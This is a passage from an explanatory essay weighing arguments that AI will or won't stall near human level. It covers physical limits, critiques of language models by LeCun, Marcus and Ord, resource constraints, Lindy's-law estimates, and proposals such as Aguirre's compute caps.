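Cannell answered that he was describing conventional computers, which lose this energy every time they erase a bit or send a signal. Recovering it would require reversible computers, which avoid destroying information. Almost nobody is trying to build them, and they may never be practical at room temperature. He accepted that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing, because the original post had already excluded exotic computers.

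Both sides can be right, because they are calculating different limits. Cannell's claim is about machines that people know how to build. Only Landauer's limit would constrain every irreversible machine that anyone might invent, and the physicist Jess Riedel told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that the brain's computation was very unlikely to be anywhere near that limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020).

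Even if Cannell is right about energy, that doesn't rule out AI exceeding people. He says explicitly that he doesn't believe AI is limited to human ability, and he expects it to transform the world gradually. He is arguing against the idea that an AI slightly smarter than its makers could become enormously more efficient within days on the same hardware. If the brain is already efficient, chips will have little efficiency left to gain by the time AI matches the brain, and progress after that will be slower.

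Energy efficiency also matters less for machines than for animals. Readers of Cannell's post compared birds with aeroplanes. A bird flies a long way on little food, but an airline can buy fuel, and its passengers care more about speed. Cannell estimated that 1,000 graphics chips, using a megawatt in total, could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network. Each copy would use a kilowatt, about 100 times what he thinks a brain uses. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each copy would cost less than $900 a year. That wouldn't deter an employer who would otherwise pay a researcher's salary, although the chips would cost much more than the electricity.

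### How much faster a machine could think

The ten-million-fold difference in the table above is in switching speed, which is a poor guide to thinking speed. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, by supposing that it takes 1,000 sequential transistor steps to do the work of a single neural signal. Even then, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a 40-year career's worth of thinking in about a day and a half.

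Cannell disagrees, because a fast chip can work only on data that reaches it. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates that a 2021 graphics chip had enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at brain speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. Buying 1,000 chips to get enough memory would also provide 1,000 times the computing power. That could run 1,000 copies at brain speed, but not one copy 1,000 times faster. He thinks the brain is slow because a slow machine with a huge memory makes better use of limited energy than a fast machine with a small one.

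Good anticipated part of this in 1965. He expected computers to reach a million times the brain's pulse speed, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to do a vast number of things at once, because the brain does.

Cannell's argument assumes that the machine works much as a brain does. One reader objected that there may be good methods that need thousands of sequential steps, which evolution could never have found because neurons are too slow to use them. Bostrom says that anything the brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps. Whatever the theoretical limit, MIRI notes that AI systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any person. So a machine as capable as a good researcher would probably be much faster than one, though nobody can calculate how much faster from transistor speeds.

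### Deutsch and universal explainers

Some people accept that machines can be faster than humans but deny that they can be superior in any deeper way. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers. He compares human minds to general-purpose computers, each of which can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. People create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and Deutsch sees no reason why some truths should be explicable only to a higher kind of mind. People can use paper and computers when an explanation takes too much memory or calculation for a brain.

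If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence would not differ from people the way people differ from dogs, because dogs can't create explanations. His claim is difficult to test, since nobody can produce an explanation that people can't understand and then show that it is good.

But his argument doesn't settle how fast or how expensive a computation will be. A laptop from 1995 is as universal as a modern data centre, but it is too slow to be practical for training a language model. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions in a second. A person with a pencil could do the same work, but at one position a second, without sleeping, it would take nearly four months. The person could understand every step of the program's calculation and still be unable to beat it in a game.

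A machine that found in a day explanations that would take physicists a century would be superintelligent, even if the physicists could understand every one of them afterwards. Deutsch's view also doesn't imply that AI must stay below human level. If universality comes from running the right kind of program, a computer could have it too.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but expect people to become more powerful along with it. They make an exception for work where speed is decisive, such as chess, where a person helping a strong program can hardly do better than accept its moves.

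The size of that exception depends on how quickly people can check the work. If an AI did an eight-hour task 10,000 times faster than a person, it would finish in about three seconds. If a colleague then took ten minutes to check the result, the team would be about 200 times slower than the AI alone. The delay might be well worth it in a hospital. In a race between companies, a team that skipped the check would have a large advantage whenever the AI was right.

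### Faster thinking and better thinking

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that making human-level AI faster might only produce a very fast mind of the same quality. In his analogy, a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

Hutter, a computer scientist who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, explores this distinction by imagining a simulated society in which people and their surroundings all speed up together. Nobody inside would notice any change or become cleverer. If a thinker speeds up but its surroundings don't, it gets more time to consider each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from the same information. A scientist who thought 10,000 times faster than normal would experience a one-day experiment as a wait of 27 years.

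Speed still matters more for people than for Walsh's dog. Chess players play better with two hours on the clock than with two minutes, because they know how to use the time. The dog is also evidence that minds can differ in quality, since people are better than dogs at chess for reasons other than speed. Hutter makes the same comparison between dogs and worms, and finds it plausible that minds could surpass humans' in the same way. The objection shows that AI will stay limited only if minds can't get much better in quality than human ones.

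### A measure of intelligence with a maximum

Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg have a formal measure of intelligence, and it does have a maximum. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment can be any task or world that an agent might have to deal with. The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every computable environment μ

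V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

A version with three environments shows how the score works. If their shortest descriptions are one, two and three bits long, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 in them scores 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.625. The highest possible score is 0.875, for an agent that earns full marks in all three. The complete version has infinitely many environments, but the rules for writing the descriptions ensure that the weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either.

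The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen and chooses the action that does best on average across them. AIXI would need infinite computation, so real machines can only approximate it.

Hutter says that the maximum, taken at face value, would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but a score that stops at 1 can hide very large differences in what agents can do. Suppose one system succeeds at 99% of the steps in a project and another at 99.99%. If the project has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, the first system would finish about once in 23,000 attempts and the second about 90% of the time. Hutter similarly suggests that a tiny advantage near the top of the scale might decide which agent wins a competition.

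The formula also doesn't show where people are on the scale. Nobody can calculate this, because no program can compute K for every environment. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but says he can't rule it out.

His examples from games show why the height of the maximum matters more than its existence. Chess and noughts and crosses can both be played perfectly. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw with them. Perfect chess would take far more computation than anyone has, but Stockfish, though imperfect, is already far better than any person.

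### Errors that nobody can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor think many important real-world tasks are more like noughts and crosses than chess. They argue that these tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no method can remove because the outcome is partly random. For example, nobody can call fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

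A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything that anyone could find out in advance. The best possible forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of 0.21. Someone who says 60% can expect 0.22. If trained forecasters are already that close, a superintelligence could improve their expected score by only 0.01.

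The answer depends on how much anyone could find out in advance. A forecaster who knew how every voter was leaning might justifiably say 98%, and could then expect a score of 0.02. Much of the error that looks irreducible to a team with a few polls might come from not having information that the team has no time to collect or read. Some error would remain, because a scandal in the last week of a campaign may leave no trace beforehand.

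*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions need more precise wording, since it isn't clear how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as overconfidence or impatience. They also set a demanding standard for persuasion. In one study they discuss, the largest sacrifice an AI asked of participants was to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They argue that people often give to charity anyway, so the study is little evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

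Even if both predictions are right, AI could still gain a lot from small advantages. European roulette gives the casino an edge of only 2.7% on each bet, which is enough to make money reliably over thousands of bets. A trader who forecast slightly better than everyone else could do the same. The predictions also cover only two kinds of work. In mathematics, a proof is either valid or not, so randomness doesn't limit how good a mathematician can be.

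### What chaos rules out

Chaos limits prediction even when nothing is random. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once its error is about 1,000 times the original size. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, the forecast lasts for about ten doublings, or 20 days.

If a superintelligence then measured the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely, its errors would need another ten doublings to reach the same size, which would add 20 days to the forecast. A millionfold improvement would add 40 days, and a billionfold improvement 60. The extra time is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the improvement. In the real atmosphere, the gains would be even smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

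So no amount of intelligence would let a machine predict next year's weather day by day, or anything that depends sensitively on it. This limit lies close enough to human ability that a superintelligence would run into it too, but it only limits prediction. A person balancing a broom upright on one hand can't predict which way it will tip in a minute, but can keep it up by watching it and making small corrections. Faster reactions make this easier. An AI that managed a power grid or a company could similarly correct its mistakes as it went along.

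### Where the limits are

Intelligence has physical limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and there is only so much matter to build computers from. The speed of light also limits vehicles, but knowing that would not have been enough to predict whether cars would outrun horses. To conclude that AI will stay near human level, one needs evidence that some limit is near human level on most kinds of intellectual work.

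There is little evidence that human ability is close to an upper limit. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to one, and Hutter finds no good arguments that people are near the top even of what biology could produce. Differences between people also suggest there is room above us. The world's best noughts and crosses player is no better than an ordinary adult, because both play perfectly. But the best mathematicians are far better than ordinary adults, and better than most other mathematicians. If people were near the limit in mathematics, these gaps ought to be smaller.

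Even if there is no ceiling, progress could still stop near human level if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving with each generation of machines, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it started. Chalmers expects larger gains, since a small increase in ability can lead to new discoveries about how to build intelligent systems. Whether he is right depends on how AI research works in practice and can't be determined from the laws of physics.

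## The case that current methods or resources will run out

Someone can accept that AI could in principle far surpass humans and still expect it to stall well below its theoretical limit. Current methods may not be good enough, or the text, chips, electricity and money they use may run short. Either way, the stall would last until somebody found a better method or a new supply.

### What language models may be missing

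Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are useful but will never reach human-level intelligence. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to start AMI, which has reportedly raised $1 billion to build a different kind of AI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

LeCun's main evidence is that AI is much better with symbols than with objects. In October he pointed out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He also said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

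LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a world model. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A robot with a good world model could clear a table by imagining several ways to stack the plates, predicting which stacks would topple, and choosing one that wouldn't. A language model has learned which words tend to follow others, and people seldom write about how objects like stacked plates behave.

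LeCun also argues, based on the amount of data available, that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence, as 杨 (2026) reported at the end of November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LeCun says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the text on the public internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so it takes in about 115 terabytes through sight alone.

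LeCun's calculation doesn't account for how much a child can learn from each byte. A baby who looks at the ceiling for an hour receives about seven gigabytes and learns very little from them. People who are born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes and grow up just as intelligent as anyone else. They learn by touching things and moving around, so LeCun may still be right that a mind has to deal with the world directly, but the number of terabytes isn't a good reason to think so. His conclusion also applies only to text, and developers already train their leading models on images and video too.

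It is also unclear how much this weakness matters for superintelligence. An AI that couldn't load a dishwasher could still do nearly all intellectual work, unless that work needs the same kind of understanding, as planning a chemistry experiment probably does. LeCun says an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions in the digital world too, which makes his claim easier to test. Agents can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a week, which seems hard to do without anticipating the effects of many of their actions.

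In October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which, they say, a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). This suggests that other methods may need far smaller models for some purposes, but not that language models can't improve further. LeCun himself doesn't expect AI to stay limited. He told an audience at Brown University that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. His disagreement with MIRI about the arrival of more capable AI is therefore mostly about the pathway and the date.

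### Marcus on the mathematical results

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised language models for years, and the mathematical results of 2026 are the hardest evidence for him to explain. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but doesn't think it shows that AGI is close.

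Marcus gives two main reasons. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work over several months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The work also relied on the proof-checking program Lean and its library mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that many people had spent years translating into a form Lean can check. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but didn't lead to much outside chess.

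The comparison with Deep Blue is only partly fair, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people also use Claude to write programs and draft letters. Marcus has long thought that AGI will need neural networks combined with something else, and a language model working with Lean is one such combination. If he is right, developers may be able to add some missing ingredients to language models without replacing them.

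Marcus was less definite in October, when OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to check. He complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or said how often the model failed. Those facts would help settle the question, because a model that solves one problem in three is very different from one that solves one in ten thousand.

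Critics have proposed many limits on language models, and several turned out not to exist. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, had been sure that a system trained to predict the next word couldn't write more than a few coherent paragraphs. Others thought that language models could reason only a fixed number of steps ahead, until developers had them write out their reasoning before answering. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini compares the search for AI to trying to reach the moon with a tower and then with a hot-air balloon. Physics explains why neither can work, but no such law applies to language models.

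Carlini asks anyone who believes AI has a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and to admit the mistake if AI passes it. This is a good test of a sceptic's honesty, but AI passing many named limits wouldn't prove that no limit exists. Carlini accepts this, and in March 2025 he still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential progress, though he had no idea what.

### Learning by imitating people

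Another argument is that a system trained to imitate people can't become much better than them. In the first stage of training, a language model gets the best score by predicting what a person would have written, mistakes included. If the author of a web page got a physics question wrong, the model loses marks for predicting the right answer. More text and more computation should then improve the imitation without making the model better than people. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun made a related point in October, saying that outside mathematics and software, today's AI replays knowledge that people have already accumulated.

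But predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. A chemist who publishes a table of measurements only has to copy the numbers from an instrument. Predicting those numbers would take more knowledge of chemistry than the chemist has. People also make different mistakes, so a model that learns what they usually do can avoid many individual errors. Carlini mentions language models that played chess better than anyone whose games they had trained on. Even a model that only matched the best specialist in each field would have far more expertise than any one person.

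None of this shows that imitation alone could produce superintelligence. An idea nobody has had won't be in the text a model learns from, and averaging doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

Developers mainly get around this problem by using reinforcement learning rather than relying on imitation. The model is rewarded for a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, whether or not any person would have written it, so human ability no longer sets the standard. This is probably why LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and software, where automatic checking is easiest. The imitation argument therefore depends on whether trial and error can also work in other fields.

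### When nobody can check the answer

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies the risks of AI, doubts that trial-and-error learning will work as well elsewhere. In July 2026 he gave the example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned how to make money from one.

Learning to run a café by trial and error would be much harder for an AI than learning to program. If a program's tests take ten seconds, one computer can check 100,000 attempts in about 12 days, and 1,000 computers can do it in about 17 minutes. If a café takes a year to fail and loses $100,000, then 100,000 failed cafés would lose $10 billion. Even if they all opened on the same day, the AI would have to wait a year to learn from the first failure. It would also be hard to tell why each café failed, because the cause could be bad coffee, high rent or roadworks outside.

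The same difficulty exists within mathematics. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Ord thinks choosing good questions and inventing new concepts are the more important part of the subject, and says that AI has not shown it can do either. His example is Claude Shannon, who invented information theory and so let people ask questions that nobody could state before.

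*A Bear Case*, an essay from March 2025, firmly predicted that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification", and would turn language models into reliable tools for some fixed tasks but not into AGI. Its reason was that a language model can be excellent at one task and hopeless at a very similar one, even though anyone who could do the first could do the second. It concluded that language models solve problems close to ones in their training data, and that people overestimate them because nobody knows what that data contains.

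The essay also predicted that longer reasoning would not lead to AI solving mathematics, and said that if it did, the other predictions might be invalid. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but it has done far more than the essay predicted. Supporters of the essay can reply that mathematics is the easiest field to check, so success there fits the main prediction. The important evidence will come from work that is hard to check, such as designing tests. METR's ratings of AI-designed tests have improved, which is a small sign that the main prediction may be wrong.

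There are several ways that an AI might learn to run a café without bankrupting 100,000 of them:

- Developers could collect the emails and accounts of people who have run cafés, and train a model on those.
- They could build a simulated café and let the model practise there, though it would learn the simulation's mistakes as well.
- Another AI could mark the model's plans. *A Bear Case* expected this to give a limited improvement, since the marks are only as good as the marker's judgement.
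- The model could learn general skills from checkable work, such as planning and noticing errors, and apply them to cafés.

People are the best evidence that one of these, or something else, can work. Many café owners succeed on their first or second attempt. They use what they already know about customers, money and coffee, and they quickly notice when something is going wrong. So learning a trade doesn't have to take 100,000 failures. Ord's example shows that the current method is inefficient, and developers who want to sell AI to businesses have a strong reason to find a better one.

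### Text, chips, electricity and money

Progress could also stall because a resource runs short, even if the methods keep working. Text is the closest to its limit. By LeCun's figures, a typical model already trains on about 20 trillion of the 20 to 30 trillion tokens available, so developers can't collect much more. Ord points out that a year of new books and scientific papers adds little to the total.

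*But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that better methods must be possible because people learn from much less data than AI does. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. A language model trains on roughly 90,000 tokens for each of those words. LeCun's calculation that a small child has received as much data as a language model seems to contradict this, but he counts everything that reaches the eyes, and the argument works best for words. People born blind are evidence for the argument, because they learn without trillions of words or terabytes of video.

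People inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which a language model has to learn from scratch, but that inheritance is small. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, less than many film files, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Whatever method of learning evolution produced has to fit in the rest. It is harder to predict when researchers will find a comparable method, because the existence of human beings doesn't show how long that will take. In the meantime, a text shortage matters least for checkable tasks, because trial and error gives models new training material there.

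AI developers would run out of money within about ten years if spending on training runs kept growing as it did in the early 2020s. Carlini put the cost of the most expensive run at a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later, a thousandfold increase, or about fourfold a year. Starting from $30 million in 2024, the same growth would bring the cost to $30 billion in 2029, nearly $500 billion in 2031, and $30 trillion in 2034. The world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year. So spending on each run will have to grow more slowly by the early 2030s, even if investors remain enthusiastic about AI.

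Chip production could cause a similar slowdown. Ord notes that the supply of computation grew quickly partly because companies redirected existing chip production towards AI, which they can do only once. Suppose AI used 10% of the world's advanced chip production and that share tripled every year. After about two years, AI would be using all of it, and AI's chip supply could then grow only as fast as manufacturers built new factories, perhaps 20% or 30% a year. These numbers are invented, but any figures where AI's use grows much faster than production would lead to a sharp slowdown.

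There is less reason to think that electricity will stop progress at a fixed date, because AI keeps getting more efficient. If Anyone Builds It says that leading AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, these gains could increase effective compute about fourfold in a year (1.4 × 2.8) and about a thousandfold in five years without more electricity.

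That calculation is probably too optimistic, because researchers found those improvements while their supply of chips for experiments was growing quickly. Even so, a shortage of power stations or chips would more likely slow progress than end it, because people could still think of better methods.

Investors could also stop paying long before the money ran out. Carlini compares AI with the American space programme. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958. Its funding rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and by the end of 1972 it had put twelve people on the moon. Someone extrapolating in the mid-1960s might have expected a moon base and people on Mars. But NASA's share of the budget then halved, and more than fifty years later nobody had walked on the moon again. The landings stopped because they were extremely expensive and didn't pay for themselves, not because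 rockets had reached a physical limit.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI is different now because it earns money. The AI winters came when governments lost patience, whereas ChatGPT brought in $3.7 billion in 2024 and private investors now put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI. This makes another winter less likely, but private investors can also lose patience, as they did with internet companies in 2000. Marcus wrote in November that AI was still not profitable enough to justify the investment. If he is right, investment could shrink while the technology is still improving.

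### Byrnes's view: a stall that doesn't last

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, believes language models will never become superintelligent, but he still expects superintelligence. He thinks somebody will eventually discover a different paradigm that works more like the human brain and is far more powerful. If he is right, the weaknesses of language models are less reassuring than people often take them to be.

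Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system and the main source of human intelligence. The same brain design, almost unchanged, enabled people to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, while developers work hard to gather training data for every new skill they want a language model to have. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models don't have and researchers haven't yet found.

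He expects the discovery to be sudden. He guesses that reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 more person-years of research once the new kind of AI can do anything impressive that existing AI can't. Existing computers would be more than enough to run it. On this view, a stall in language models could be followed by faster progress than anyone had seen before.

Critics of this view reply that any new paradigm would start out weak and inefficient. Companies would combine it with language models and sell the result, and it would need years of improvement before it surpassed people. They add that evolution could only have built the brain through many small steps that were each useful, so researchers should be able to benefit from some of the pieces before they have them all. Byrnes answers that the brain's evolution doesn't count against his claim. He thinks the cortex is what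 matters, and that the other parts of the brain are either irrelevant to language models or based on ideas researchers already know. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that copying a design is different from evolving it. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

Another objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it, given how much money it would make. In 2025 Byrnes replied that a million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis had long gone unclaimed because the problem was hard. Since then a mathematician and a language model have proved it. His point still holds, since a valuable discovery can go unmade for a long time. But the proof also shows that language models can help make such discoveries, perhaps including the one that replaces them. Byrnes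 thinks they will be useful research tools but doubts that they will find the new paradigm by themselves. He thinks an AGI should be able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, and a proof doesn't test that ability.

### Whether a new paradigm would arrive in time

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that even people who are sure AGI needs a new paradigm shouldn't assume AGI is far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he predicts that if language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, then one would work and progress would continue from where it had stopped.

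Alexander also thinks a new paradigm would develop faster than the last one did. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. He says most of that time went on building larger and larger models. Companies now have the data centres, so they could immediately test a new idea at a huge scale.

This is plausible if the new paradigm can use the same chips and the companies still have money. But investors would be most likely to leave during a stall. Alexander's own history of the airspeed record, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, shows that replacements don't always come. Jets replaced propellers, and each new kind of engine took over when the previous one reached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next kind.

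### Lindy's law

To estimate how soon a new paradigm might come, Alexander uses Lindy's law. This is a rule for guessing how long something will last when nobody understands what keeps it going. It says that the median remaining time is equal to the time it has lasted so far. If a process has lasted *t* years, then:

P(lasts *s* more years) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to be any moment in the process's life. If the process will last at least *s* more years, its whole life is at least *t* + *s* years, and the present falls within the first *t*/(*t* + *s*) of it. A random moment has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of falling in that part, which is one half when *s* equals *t*.

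Alexander explains the idea with geysers. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago should expect another eruption fairly soon. The formula gives a 10/70, or 14%, chance that it stays quiet for the next hour, and so an 86% chance that it erupts. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is about one in 900 million.

He applies the rule to AI twice. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the chance of waiting at least three more years for an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that one comes within three years. He also dates the current trend of improvement through larger models to 2019, seven years earlier. The chance that this trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends within two years is 22%.

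| | Ends or arrives within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend ends (7 years old) | 22% | 30% | 59% |
| Advance as big as the transformer (9 years since the last) | 18% | 25% | 53% |

The chance that no advance as big as the transformer comes within five years is 9/14, or 64%. If that is independent of the 22% chance that the trend ends within two years, the chance of both is 22% × 64%, or about 14%. By this estimate, a stall that starts soon and lasts for several years is unlikely but quite possible. The real figure might be lower, because researchers would look harder for a new approach once the old one had failed.

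### Why the rule may mislead

Lindy's law works only if nothing is known about how long a process should last. Applied to a 90-year-old woman, it would give her a 50% chance of reaching 180, which nobody would accept because people know how long humans live. AI is an intermediate case. Nobody knows why larger models are more capable or when that might stop, but spending on training certainly can't quadruple every year for another decade. Alexander accepts that understanding the process is better than using the law, and offers the law as a default for people who don't trust any detailed model.

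The answer also depends on when one thinks the current trend began. His list of landmarks dates modern deep learning to 2010 and models that reason at length before answering to 2024. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 11% if it began in 2010 and 50% if it began in 2024. The rule gives no way to choose between these dates, so a person who wanted a particular answer could easily find a date that produced it.

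Another assumption is that the present is a random moment. People tend to ask how long a trend will last when something unusual has just happened, such as a sudden run of successes or the first signs of trouble. So they may ask near the trend's beginning or end more often than they would if they asked at random.

Alexander's list shows how badly the rule can do. The last landmark before modern deep learning is the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in 1967. Someone using the rule in 1969 would have expected the next big advance in about two years, and given only a 5% chance to a wait of 41 years or more. It took 41 years. Alexander thinks progress should now be faster than the rule predicts, because far more people work on AI and AI is starting to help them. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of how AI research works, which the rule does not use.

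The rule also can't show that the next advance would be enough for superintelligence. A new paradigm as important as the transformer might let AI learn from few examples but leave it just as bad at choosing research questions. If superintelligence needs several advances of that size, the 25% chance applies only to the first.

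## The case that choice or lack of demand will keep AI limited

Researchers could learn how to build superintelligence and still never build it. Governments could forbid the work, researchers could refuse to do it, or customers could decide that the AI they already have is good enough. The argument that superintelligence will eventually arrive fails if people permanently stop trying to build it.

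### Proposals to stop on purpose

*Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) argues that superintelligence is coming soon on the current path, but that its supposed inevitability is "a choice masquerading as fate". Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He wants governments to hold AI's general ability at about the human level.

Aguirre worries most about AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He would allow systems that lack one of these properties, and thinks they could give people almost everything they want from AI. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins very well, and needed about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He accepts that some cures would come later without AGI, and considers this a real drawback.

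His plan would cap the computation used to build any AI system at 10²⁷ operations, and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. It would also make developers liable for any harm done by systems that combine all three dangerous properties, even if the developers had been careful.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips. Those companies could design chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence, or chips whose location can be verified. A chip that replies to a signal within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

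Ord also thinks a ban on superintelligence is possible. He prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause is supposed to end by itself, while a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He doesn't yet know where to draw the line. It could be a maximum level of ability, a speed limit on yearly progress, or a limit on how much companies can use AI to do AI research.

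### Technologies that stopped short

The air speed record in Astral Codex Ten's example has stood since 1976, when an American spy plane called the SR-71 Blackbird set it. Much higher speeds are physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane, flew twice as fast in 1967, but it didn't qualify for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. Cost was probably the main reason that nobody built a faster successor to the Blackbird. The air force used the plane to take photographs, and satellites could take many of the same ones without risking a pilot.

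AI could stall for the same reason if cheaper systems did what customers wanted. A law firm that is happy with this year's model has little reason to pay ten times as much for one that can also do original physics research. But anyone who wants an AI to do that research would have no cheaper substitute.

Cost and law stopped supersonic airliners. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because sonic booms disturbed people. Concorde was therefore useful mainly over oceans. It also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and only 14 entered airline service.

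Passengers also gain less from each further increase in speed. Doubling the speed of an eight-hour flight saves four hours, but doubling it again saves only two. Some uses of AI are similar, since there is a limit to how much better an email can get. But in research, a more capable model might find a drug that a weaker one never would.

The possible rewards are also much larger for AI. Aguirre says companies hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating people's work. Even 1% would be a trillion dollars a year. AI developers use their own models for research, so they would want better ones even if the public didn't, at least while they could afford to make them. Lack of demand could slow AI for years, but is unlikely to keep it limited permanently while better models remain useful for research.

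Laws could greatly weaken demand. The American supersonic ban removed so many routes that few airlines wanted supersonic airliners, even though the airliners themselves remained legal. Aguirre's liability rules could similarly make AGI too risky to sell without forbidding it. But laws can change. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the supersonic ban, and companies were already designing new supersonic airliners.

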